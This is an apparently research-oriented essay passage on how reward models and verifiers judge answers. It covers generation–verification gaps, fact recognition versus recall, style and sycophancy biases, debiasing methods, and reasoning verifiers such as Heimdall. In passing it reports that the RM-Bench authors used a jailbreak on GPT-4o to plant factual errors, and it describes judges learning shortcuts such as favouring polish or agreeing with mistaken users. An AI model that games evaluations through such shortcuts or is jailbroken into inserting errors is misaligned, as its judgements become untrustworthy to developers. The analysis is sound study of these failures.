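The sudoku result is more surprising. Checking a grid of sixteen numbers is trivial, yet only the largest model gained from it, nearly tripling its accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that pre-training text contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku, and that smaller models can't reason well enough to make up for the lack of examples. Razin and colleagues' much smaller model could check Hamiltonian cycles, but only after training on that task. A backbone may therefore not learn a check from pre-training, even one that is simple and easy to teach.

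### Models that already check their own work

Results from newer models complicate the finding that the gap grows with pre-training. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic, commonsense and factual knowledge. Their measure, verifier gain, is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers, so it equals the generation–verification gap for a judge that only accepts or rejects. To check that it predicts improvement in practice, they took 144 combinations of solver and judge and had the solver try again until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times. The improvement tracked the predicted gain.

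Models that solved more problems generally judged answers more accurately. But they gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judging those of related models, and most from judging those of models from another family. Models trained to reason at length, such as Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, gained very little from judging their own answers.

This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, but their models were older. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check adds little. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The contrast is large, although such phrases don't prove that the models really checked anything.

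Some of the difference between families may again come from how many errors there are to remove. A strong model makes few errors itself, while the models it judges from other families are weaker on average. That can't be the whole explanation, because stronger solvers were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or a model in their own family, and slightly less likely to accept one from another family.

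This is a reason to be careful about sharing a backbone between the reward model and the policy, as Meta did for Llama 2. The reward model may score the policy's mistakes highly for the same reasons the policy made them. However, Lu and colleagues tested ordinary language models prompted to act as judges, and preference training might reduce the effect.

### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

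Davidson and colleagues studied factual knowledge more closely by teaching models 150 invented facts, which couldn't have been in their earlier training data. One was that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences expressing each fact and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on them. After each pass through the data, they asked each model to name the cure, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and to say whether a wrong candidate was.

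Every model learned to verify a fact before it learned to produce it. For a time, some models could verify facts well above chance but produce almost none of them. The two abilities usually converged with more training. So a model can sometimes judge a factual answer it couldn't have given, but mainly when it has seen the fact a few times and not fully learned it.

When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models. Preference training is also further training on other material, so it may damage a backbone's ability to recognise facts less than its ability to recall them. That is a guess, because Davidson and colleagues didn't train any reward models.

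GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, whose training data is secret, showed a similar pattern. They were tested on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which the web covers in very different amounts. For the most obscure facts, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With more coverage they could verify it but often not produce it, and with a great deal of coverage they could do both. Share prices reached this last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it.

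For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. At those rates, if half the answers in a set were right, 87% of the ones it accepted would be right, a gap of 37 points over the full set. Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one point on factual questions.

The models in the two experiments differ by two years of progress, but the source of the wrong answers probably matters too. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves, while Song and colleagues had each model judge its own mistakes. A model's own mistakes are probably harder to catch than supplied ones, just as natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones in RewardBench 2. A reward model judges the policy's natural mistakes, so its situation when judging facts may be closer to Song and colleagues' experiment.

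Models can miss a wrong answer that is close to the right one. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a given song held a given position in the American pop charts in a given week. The models rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than they rejected one that had held the same position a week earlier or later. This would make sense if they judge answers partly by familiarity, since the neighbouring song appears in the training text next to that position and nearly that date.

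Facts that change cause a related problem. When the researchers rewrote the training sentences to give an invented fact a new answer, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. Writers seldom state that an old answer no longer holds. If reward models inherit this tendency to accept both answers, they may fail to penalise an outdated response, even when the backbone can produce the current answer.

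Smaller versions of the commercial models lost more of their ability to reject wrong statements than of their ability to accept right ones, which suggests that a reward model with a small backbone would accept more false claims. A second opinion from a model in another family is also less independent than one might expect. On share prices, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate, but they failed on the same questions at over twice the rate expected by chance.

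### Larger backbones and more preference pairs

The judges so far have been language models answering a prompt. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead trained reward models, using the Bradley–Terry loss on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The answer with more net votes counted as the better one. They used Qwen2.5 backbones with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and measured the loss on other test sets during training. The training pairs were the same at each size, so differences between the loss curves come mainly from the backbones.

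The results fell into three groups:

- On tests of deceptive answers, where someone had inserted factual errors or written a polished reply to the wrong question, the loss fell steadily with more data at every size.
- On tests with a verifiable answer, in mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them, and the middle one got worse on some of the hardest.
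- On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no lasting improvement at any size.

The contrast between deceptive and verifiable answers fits the earlier results on planted and natural errors, because most tests with verifiable answers used genuine mistakes by strong language models. For subjective preference, the researchers suspect a mismatch between the styles their models favoured and those the test labels favoured. Their models gave less weight to length and formatting as training went on, while some of the people and models that labelled the test sets still favoured long answers.

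A falling loss doesn't always mean better rankings, but Wang and colleagues also report accuracies for reward models they trained further on ordinary preference data. The table shows these accuracies, in per cent, after training on about 800,000 pairs, with a correction for length and formatting. The first figure in each cell is for a model that started from the plain backbone, and the second is for one that started from WorldPM.

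| Test | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Planted factual errors | 82.2 / 82.6 | 85.7 / 84.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.0 / 70.3 | 79.0 / 79.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3 / 57.6 | 62.5 / 63.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 79.0 / 80.2 | 79.4 / 83.0 |
| Users' preferences | 66.2 / 66.8 | 68.1 / 68.9 |

Without WorldPM, the larger backbone added 11 points on general knowledge but only 3.5 on planted errors. On graduate-level science, even the larger reward models preferred the wrong answer in more than a third of pairs, and the smaller ones did only slightly better than chance. Preference data seems to have done little to make up for knowledge the backbone lacked.

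A smaller result also suggests that much of the judgement came from the backbone. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3% on RewardBench, compared with 84.4% for one trained on the whole site. A model can learn to prefer clear and complete answers from pairs about mathematics, but it can't have learned much from them about the other subjects in the test.

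*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later compared backbones for Nvidia's own reward model, training each on the same 82,000 pairs and testing it on RewardBench. Accuracy rose with size, from 92.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 95.2% for the 72-billion-parameter version. The larger models were also less easily swayed by style. These scores are close to RewardBench's maximum, which may hide larger differences on subtle errors.

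Starting from WorldPM helped early in training, but the plain 72-billion-parameter model caught up and finished slightly ahead, at 95.2% against 94.1%. The accuracies reported for WorldPM also suggest that its advantage depends on how much preference data the model is trained on afterwards. For the 72-billion-parameter model, WorldPM added 8.3 points on programming after training on 7,000 pairs, but only 0.1 after 800,000. In mathematics the gain shrank from 7.2 to 3.7 points, so the extra pre-training on votes wasn't always redundant.

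Backbones trained to reason did worse. Qwen3-14B scored 46.4% in its reasoning mode, which is below chance, so missing knowledge can't explain the result. Nvidia's developers suspected that their preference data didn't suit that mode. With reasoning switched off, the same backbone reached 91.7%, still below the 93.2% of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size. It trailed by about two points even on RewardBench's Reasoning section. Ahrabian and colleagues found that a backbone's general ability usually predicts the accuracy of the reward model built on it, but training a model to solve harder problems doesn't automatically improve its scores as a judge.

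### Trained on easy problems, used on hard ones

People can't reliably label answers they can't check, so labels are scarcest for the problems on which a good judge would be most useful. One proposal is to train a reward model on easy problems and rely on it for hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a dataset of problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on levels 1 to 3 to grade each step of a solution, then used them on levels 4 and 5. The underlying models were the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics.

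Sun and colleagues mostly used the scores for weighted voting. The policy generates many solutions to a problem, and each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the reward model's score. This beat an unweighted majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems than on the easy ones. Even the 7-billion-parameter reward model improved the answers of the 34-billion-parameter policy. They conclude that the ability to evaluate solutions carries over from easy to hard problems better than the ability to solve them.

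The results from reinforcement learning are weaker. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter policy solved 12.2% of the hard problems. Training on easy problems with a reward for correct final answers raised this to 14.1%, and adding hard problems scored by the reward model raised it to 14.9%. The test set has roughly 260 hard problems, so the second gain is about two more problems solved. On a second training set, the corresponding difference was 0.7 points.

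They also trained a reward model on introductory programming problems and had it choose among 16 programs written by the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. On interview-level problems, the share of programs that passed every test rose from 3.3% for a single attempt to 10.7%. On competition problems, it rose from zero to 3%, or three problems out of 100.

These experiments show that a reward model can pick out rare correct answers to problems harder than any in its labeled training data. They don't show that it can judge answers beyond what its underlying model knows or can work out, because the policy had to produce a correct solution first, and in most of the comparisons the policy and reward model were the same size. The difficulty levels also reflect how hard the problems are for people, and Llemma's pre-training data may have included many similar problems.

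*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found comparable results for models that answer questions directly. Training on easy data gave 70–100% of the improvement over an untrained baseline that training on hard data gave. This share began to fall once the difference in difficulty was large enough. The study couldn't rule out that the models had memorised some of the hard answers. It could also only use questions that people are able to label, so it doesn't show what happens on questions they can't.

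Nvidia's later results with reward models on hard mathematics were less encouraging. Its 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 98.4% on RewardBench's Reasoning section, yet *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that keeping mathematics prompts in the reinforcement learning stage that used a reward model lowered the policy's results on a 2025 competition by 2%. The developers also found that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made the policy's training unstable. They removed the mathematics prompts from that stage and trained the policy on mathematics separately, using a program that checks the final answer by fixed rules.

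## Errors the model could recognise but does not penalise

Reward models accept some wrong answers out of ignorance, meaning that the backbone has no information that marks the answer as wrong. A better backbone can fix this. Other wrong answers are accepted because of misweighting, where the backbone represents the error but something else about the response, such as its length or formatting, raises the score more than the error lowers it. Misweighting calls for different preference data or a corrected reward head. It also counts directly against the second premise, that preference training gives the score access to what the backbone can distinguish.

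### How polish can outweigh an error

Suppose a reward model computes its score like this:

$$\text{score} = \text{correctness evidence} + 0.6 \times \text{polish}$$

Correctness evidence ranges from 0 to 1 and represents all the information in the backbone that indicates the answer is right. Polish is 1 for a long, well-formatted response and 0 for a plain one.

| Response | Evidence | Polish | Score |
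|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Polished, with a subtle error | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Polished, but plainly wrong | 0.0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Polished and correct | 1.0 | 1 | 1.6 |

The model scores an unpolished correct answer above a polished answer with an obvious error, but below a polished answer with a subtle one. It detects both errors, but deducts 1.0 for the obvious one and only 0.3 for the subtle one. Any weight on polish between 0.3 and 1 gives this ranking, so a reward model can reject every obvious error and still put far too much weight on style.

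A reward model can score a polished answer with a subtle error above a plain correct one even if it fits its training labels perfectly. Suppose labellers prefer the polished response 65% of the time when two answers are equally correct, and the correct response 57% of the time when two answers are equally polished and one contains a subtle error. Labellers who like good formatting and often overlook the error would produce such labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to reward gaps of about 0.6 for polish and 0.3 for correctness, so the polished wrong answer scores about 0.3 higher than the plain correct one.

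### Telling ignorance from misweighting

Researchers can hold style constant by comparing two polished answers. In the example, the model gives the correct answer 1.6 and the one with the subtle error 1.3. If the backbone had missed the error, both would have scored 1.6.

Researchers can also prompt the backbone directly to judge whether the response is correct. If it identifies the error but the reward model built on it still ranks the response higher, the cause is misweighting. A backbone that accepts a wrong answer may still have the knowledge to reject it. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted GPT-4o's wrong answer to the primes problem although it could solve the problem itself. Length and formatting may also sway the backbone's judgement.

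Researchers can train a classifier on the reward model's hidden states to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the classifier succeeds where the reward score fails, the hidden states contain information about correctness that the reward head does not use, provided that the classifier has not merely learned to recognise hard problems.

### RM-Bench

*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that compares answers both in the same style and in styles that favour one of them. It has 1,327 prompts: 129 on general knowledge, 529 on mathematics, 228 on programming and 441 on safety. For general knowledge, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, then the researchers used a jailbreak to make it insert factual errors, and annotators checked both versions. For mathematics and programming, the researchers sampled many GPT-4o answers and kept one right and one wrong, so these errors occurred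 naturally. For safety, the worse response either refuses a harmless request or complies with a dangerous one.

GPT-4o's answers were detailed and used Markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had GPT-4o make a second version of each answer by removing the formatting, and a third by summarising the second. Each prompt then has three versions of the right response and three of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons. In the three "Normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. In the three "Easy" ones, the right response is longer or more formatted, and in the three "Hard" ones, the wrong response is longer or more formatted.

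In one example that closely resembles the toy case, a reward model built on Llama 3 gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66.

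The researchers tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of them, including the one with the highest average.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |

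The best model fell below chance on Hard pairs, and scored only 28.4% on those in mathematics. Misweighting explains only part of that drop, because a model that can't tell which answer is right may pick the better-looking one. Comparing the Easy, Normal and Hard scores roughly separates the two causes. The Skywork model scored 14.3 points higher on Easy pairs than on Normal ones, and 28.1 points lower on Hard ones. If style only decided pairs that the model couldn't otherwise rank, the gain and the loss would be about equal, because the model would get half of those pairs right when the styles match. The extra 13.8 points of loss therefore probably come from pairs that the model ranks correctly when the styles match. By this estimate, misweighting accounts for about half of the drop.

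The estimate assumes that the rewriting changed only the style, which is doubtful for some pairs. In the general-knowledge pairs, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong answers average 489. A longer answer may contain more useful information, and a summary of a wrong answer may leave out the error.

A high score on Hard pairs alone doesn't show good judgement either. SOLAR did better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, which suggests that it favours plain responses.

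Newer models score much higher on Hard pairs. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 series by Liu and colleagues, the model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 86.5%, and a version trained on the full pool of 40 million pairs scores 93.5%. That version averages 96.0% overall, so its Easy and Normal scores must average about 97%, and it can't have succeeded by preferring short answers. But these gains depend on the training data. Reward models trained on smaller public datasets in 2026 still scored between 41% and 50% on Hard pairs before any remedy was applied.

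### What reward models memorise

A preference dataset usually includes some pairs in which the shorter or plainer response won. Such pairs should teach a reward model to put less weight on style, but it may learn them one by one and apply the old rule everywhere else. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this with a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For each preference pair, it compares reward models that had the pair in their training data with reward models that didn't:

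$$\text{CM} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out})$$

If reward models trained on a pair give the labeller's choice a probability of 0.9, and models not trained on it give 0.4, CM is 0.5 and the trained models have memorised the pair. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.85, CM is 0.05 and the trained models could have ranked the pair almost as well without seeing it.

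To estimate these probabilities, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data, so that each pair was in 20 subsets and absent from five. They did this for PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community (137,000 pairs), two datasets of conversations between people and language models. The reward models were built on Llama-3.2-1B, and a smaller run with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. They then looked for features of the pairs that predicted the results.

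Most pairs had low CM, but three patterns stood out among the rest.

- The strength of the labeller's preference strongly predicted accuracy on training pairs, but hardly predicted accuracy on the same pairs when held out. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that training spends memory on easy pairs, where widening the gap between scores is a safe way to lower the loss. It would be more useful to memorise close calls, including pairs with subtle differences.
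- The models memorised quirks of each dataset. PRISM contains responses from 21 language models, and which of them wrote a response mattered more than almost anything else. In Community, CM was high for pairs from less educated participants, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment.
- On held-out pairs, the models favoured longer and more complex responses, and those that complied with the request. They ranked exceptions correctly mainly when they had trained on them. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs were ones in which the labeller had chosen a very short response, sometimes a single word.

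The first finding is less surprising for PRISM than it looks, because its training objective included preference strength and so trained the models to separate those pairs widely. But the pattern also appeared in Community, whose objective did not include preference strength. The estimates for held-out pairs are noisy because each is based on only five models, and the analysis finds associations, not causes.

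The last finding matters most for subtle errors. If a reward model learns "this short answer was better" as an isolated fact about one prompt, training on that pair doesn't lower the weight it puts on length for new prompts, and its accuracy on the training data doesn't reveal this problem. However, these datasets record people's preferences, often on controversial subjects, rather than which answers are correct, so the study doesn't show how often the memorised rules override an error the model has recognised.

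### Which biases a linear correction removes

If a bias enters the score along a single direction in the hidden states, subtracting that direction should remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this on five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older, weaker model built on DeBERTa.

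To find the direction for length, the researchers averaged the hidden states of verbose correct answers and of concise correct answers to the same questions, and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this gives a vector p. They then removed each hidden state's component along p before the head computed the score, which for a linear head gives

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = w \cdot h - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

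The subtracted term is what the score had gained or lost through p. The backbone and the head stay as they were.

All five models showed a length bias, but not all of them favoured longer answers. On school mathematics problems, the DeBERTa model did no better than chance at ranking a correct answer above a wrong one when both were about 170 words long, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that was padded to about 480 words. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias, and more often scored a concise wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected training data to counter the preference for long answers, and seem to have gone too far. The correction reduced the bias in both directions.

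Accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The models also favoured answers in particular positions in a list of options. Linear correction reduced the penalty for doubt in every model and the position bias in three. Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to the prompt, but only for questions on which the reward model had already scored the correct option highest. This is the cleanest available test of misweighting because it largely rules out ignorance, though some of the earlier choices may have been lucky guesses, especially for the DeBERTa model. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The correction couldn't reduce this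 without also reducing agreement with users who were right. A user's agreement with an answer is often evidence that the answer is correct, and the models seem to represent agreement and correctness along much the same direction.

The fifth bias concerned writing style. Rewards correlated weakly with how typical a response was of particular language models. The researchers classed this bias, too, as too entangled with content for a simple linear correction.

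*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) made a similar correction by editing the head. With a linear head, subtracting a direction from its weights has the same effect as removing it from the hidden states. *BiasReducer* learns separate directions for attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and chooses which to apply to a new dataset without using that dataset's labels. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%. Since the backbone didn't change, the edited head can only have used information that was already in the hidden states.

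Even so, higher accuracy on such pairs doesn't always mean that a model is now using knowledge it had neglected. On another test, in which style conflicts with people's preferences, the edit raised one Mistral-based model's accuracy from 20.3% to 56.1%. A model that ignored style and guessed would have scored 50%, so most of that gain required no judgement. A model built on InternLM2 rose from 50.7% to 69.6% on the same test, so its edited head must have drawn on something more useful than style.

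Removing one bias can also bring little practical gain. When Fein and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each school mathematics problem, correcting for length raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length evidently wasn't the main reason for the wrong picks.

### Training on the differences that matter

Other remedies act earlier, during training. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactual responses to find the preference pairs that teach a shortcut. For each pair, simple rules rewrite the chosen response to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content. If the reward model's preference depends heavily on those features, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses will change a lot. The method then gives the pair less weight in the Bradley–Terry loss:

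$$\text{weight} = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

Here s is the average change in the gap, plus a penalty if the preference flips. A pair whose gap changes by 0.2 without flipping gets a weight of 0.8, while a pair whose gap falls from 2.0 to −0.3 gets the minimum weight of 0.1. The reward model never trains on the rewritten responses.

Weights computed once before training lowered accuracy on Hard pairs from 41.3% to 38.5%, while weights updated throughout training raised it to 50.0%. This makes sense because an untrained head is random, so its reaction to formatting doesn't predict which shortcuts it will learn later.

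Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, also reweight pairs. They estimate how giving each training pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on the parts of RM-Bench. They then calculate weights that should improve results on Hard pairs and worsen them on Easy ones, and train again on the same data. One version sets targets for the three difficulty levels, and the other also sets separate targets for each subject. The table compares both versions with ordinary training, in percentage points.

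| Method and backbone | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, Gemma 2 9B, 3 targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Patterning, Gemma 2 9B, 15 targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +3.8 | +8.7 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | +1.4 | +4.6 |

The simpler version of patterning gained the most on Hard pairs but lost as much on Easy ones. This is the expected result if the new weights mainly stopped the model from picking the better-looking response when it couldn't tell which was right. If the model could tell but gave style too much weight, correcting the weights should help on Hard pairs with little loss on Easy ones. DynaCF comes closer to that. Its gains on Normal pairs, where style can't help or hurt, suggest that the models also became better at judging content.

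Both methods have limits. Patterning set its targets using the same benchmark that it was then evaluated on, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points with the simpler version and 4.3 with the finer one. DynaCF rewrites only the chosen responses, so it misses shortcuts that come from rejected responses, and its rules may occasionally remove useful content. Qwen3-4B still scored only at chance on Hard pairs.

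*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model to identify the differences between two responses before it chooses one. The model lists the differences, marks each as material (such as a factual error) or immaterial (usually formatting), turns the material ones into criteria and judges both responses by them. A much larger language model wrote the 50,000 examples for the first stage of training. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the reward is the verdict's score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) multiplied by a measure of how well the listed differences match a reference list.

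The researchers also trained a version rewarded only for correct verdicts, to see what the second term contributes. Its accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.4% on RewardBench but fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on RM-Bench. The share of correct verdicts without matching evidence nearly doubled, from 11.5% to 21.6%. With the full reward, RM-Bench accuracy rose to 76.1%, and the share of correct verdicts without matching evidence fell to 5.1%. So even a model that has learned to separate material from immaterial differences can return to shortcuts if training rewards only correct verdicts.

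Chen and colleagues report that their model outperforms all open reward models, but their comparison leaves out the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The scalar model in that series with a Qwen3 backbone of the same size averages 82.6% on RM-Bench. The reference lists also come from a language model, so they can't include errors that it missed. Training of this kind can raise the weight only on errors that some model has already recognised.

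### Is the fault in the data or the backbone?

Preference data pushes reward models towards favouring style. Wang and colleagues cite measurements by Singhal and colleagues showing that the longer response wins in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets. With no other information, the Bradley–Terry loss would turn those odds into a bonus of about 0.2 to 0.5 for the longer response. The subtle error in the toy case lowers the reward by 0.3, so the bonus would outweigh it at the upper end of that range but not at the lower end. Singhal and colleagues also found that reward models amplify the imbalance, so the labels don't fully explain the preference for longer responses.

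The Skywork models allow a rough comparison between the effects of reward-model training and those of the backbone. The first-generation model and its successor both use Llama 3.1 8B, but new data and training raised accuracy on Hard pairs from 46.6% to 86.5%. A second-generation model trained with the same recipe on Qwen3-8B scores 70.1%. The new data and training therefore changed accuracy by about 40 points, compared with about 16 for the change of backbone. Gaps in Llama 3.1's knowledge can't have been the main cause of the older model's failures, unless the 26 million new pairs also taught it a great deal about mathematics and programming.

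Patterning's results also suggest that much of the problem is in the data. Weights calculated for the training pairs using Gemma 2 9B reduced the bias in the 2- and 27-billion-parameter versions without recalculation, which would be unlikely if the weights only compensated for peculiarities of one model. They worked less well for Llama 3.1 8B, so the backbone still affects which pairs do harm.

The comparison is much the same for sycophancy. Although both are built on Llama 3.1 8B, the Skywork model sided with mistaken users in 31% of cases and the Allen Institute model in 58%. Replacing the Skywork model's backbone with Qwen3-8B lowered its rate only to 24%. With the smallest Qwen3 backbone, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the rate was 43%, so good data cannot always make up for a weak backbone. Qwen3-8B also did better than Llama on sycophancy but worse on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, which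 means that a backbone that helps against one bias may not help against another.

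## Whether reasoning before scoring catches more errors

A scalar reward model reads a response once and turns the final hidden state into a number. If finding an error takes several steps of calculation, one pass may not be enough, even when the backbone has the necessary knowledge. A generative reward model can write out those steps before scoring. Whether this catches more errors depends on what finding them requires and on how developers trained the model to check.

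### One solution judged in two ways

A user asks what three gross of pencils cost at 7p each. The response reads: "A gross is 144, so three gross is 432 pencils. 432 × 7 = 2,924, so they cost £29.24." The right product is 3,024.

A scalar reward model passes each token of the response through the same fixed number of layers. To detect the error, those layers would have to compute 432 × 7, or at least enough of it to conflict with the digits in the response. That conflict must then change the last token's hidden state along the direction that the reward head uses to compute the score. If the model scores this response 2.2 and the correct version 2.3, it predicts only about a 52% chance that a labeller would prefer the correct one. A developer can't tell from the 2.2 alone whether the model detected the error.

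A reasoning judge might proceed as follows:

1. It recalls that a gross is 144 and writes this down. The response uses the same number.
2. It writes 3 × 144 = 432, which also matches.
3. It splits the next product into 400 × 7 = 2,800 and 32 × 7 = 224, and adds them to get 3,024.
4. It compares 3,024 with the response's 2,924 and writes that the multiplication is wrong.
5. It writes "incorrect", and a program reads the score from that word or from its probability.

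Each result the judge writes becomes part of its input for later steps, so by step 4 it only has to compare two numbers. The judge also keeps the output layer from pre-training, so it can recall and calculate as the backbone learned to, without needing a new head to find the same information in a hidden state.

The method can still fail. In step 3, the judge might repeat the error in the response and confirm 2,924. Or the response might wrongly define a gross as 100 and then correctly calculate that 300 pencils cost £21. The arithmetic would pass every check, so the judge would reject the answer only if it had learned that a gross is 144.

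### Verifiers trained to check mathematics

The most favourable evidence for reasoning before scoring comes from mathematics. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared two process reward models built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already been trained to reason at length. One had a classification head and learned from 712,000 step labels in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematics solutions with a human-verified label for each step. The other, ThinkPRM, learned to write out a check of every step from only 1,000 examples. A larger reasoning model wrote those examples, and the researchers kept only checks whose verdicts matched the labels, which took about 8,000 labels in all.

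The two models then had to find the first wrong step in solutions from ProcessBench, a test that includes olympiad-level problems. ThinkPRM outscored the classifier by up to 8 points of F1, a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. On 200 of the hardest problems, where ThinkPRM also had to recheck its own work, the lead was 15 points. When the models picked the best of several solutions, ThinkPRM's advantage was mainly on harder problems, as one would expect if reasoning helps with steps that a single pass can't work out.

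ThinkPRM also did better outside mathematics, by 8 percentage points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming problems. The physics test has only 86 questions, so the 8-point difference is about seven questions.

A model can't learn much mathematics from a thousand examples, so most of ThinkPRM's ability to check steps probably came from its backbone. The backbone models could already reason before this training, but they were poor judges. They often tried to solve the problem afresh, got stuck in loops or never reached a verdict. Before the training, the 14-billion-parameter model's accurate checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while many of its inaccurate ones took 7,000 or 8,000.

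The comparison may also favour ThinkPRM. Its training examples came from a larger model, which could have passed on some skill. A backbone trained to reason may also be a poor base for a classifier, since Nvidia's developers found that such backbones made worse scalar reward models.

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a verifier by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 16 solutions to each competition problem in the training set. Shi and Jin left out problems on which all 16 solutions were right or all were wrong, because the verifier could otherwise learn to recognise hard problems and reject every solution to them without looking for the mistake. A verifier trained on the unfiltered data was less accurate.

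On solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Heimdall's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 94.5% during training, and its written checks grew longer. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 80.9% on the same test. (Shi and Jin also used the 2024 problems to choose the best saved copy of Heimdall, so its score is probably a little too high.)

Heimdall checks a solution by going through its steps in order and by testing its conclusions against the conditions of the problem. For example, if a solution derives a general formula for a sequence, Heimdall can calculate the third term directly and see whether the formula gives the same number. This second check can expose a wrong answer without locating the faulty step.

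Some of this skill carried over to proofs, which were not in Heimdall's training data. Experts reviewed its verdicts on ten olympiad proofs that a language model had written. Heimdall accepted both correct proofs and rejected seven of the eight flawed ones. One of the flawed proofs reached a true conclusion through a false step. Shi and Jin note that Heimdall can miss unstated assumptions that a proof relies on. Ten proofs are too few to give a reliable error rate.

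Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers reject fewer wrong answers when a stronger model wrote them. Heimdall's accuracy was still about 90% on solutions from the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That doesn't show that Heimdall rejects their wrong answers just as often, because Gemini solves most AIME problems, and a verifier that accepted all of Gemini's solutions would also look accurate.

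### Errors that repeated judgements remove

A reasoning judge can produce a different chain of reasoning each time it runs, so developers can collect several verdicts on the same response and combine them, whereas a scalar model gives the same score every time.

Combining verdicts from several runs reduces random mistakes but not consistent ones. If a judge catches a certain error 70% of the time, and its runs are independent, the majority of nine runs will catch it about 90% of the time. If the judge catches the error only 30% of the time, voting lowers that to about 10%.

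With 64 verdicts per solution, Heimdall's accuracy levelled off at about 97.5% on AIME 2024 and 96% on AIME 2025. Shi and Jin attribute the remaining mistakes to biases in the model that more sampling can't remove. Not all of these mistakes were on hard problems. Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions to one problem that the solver got right 67% of the time.

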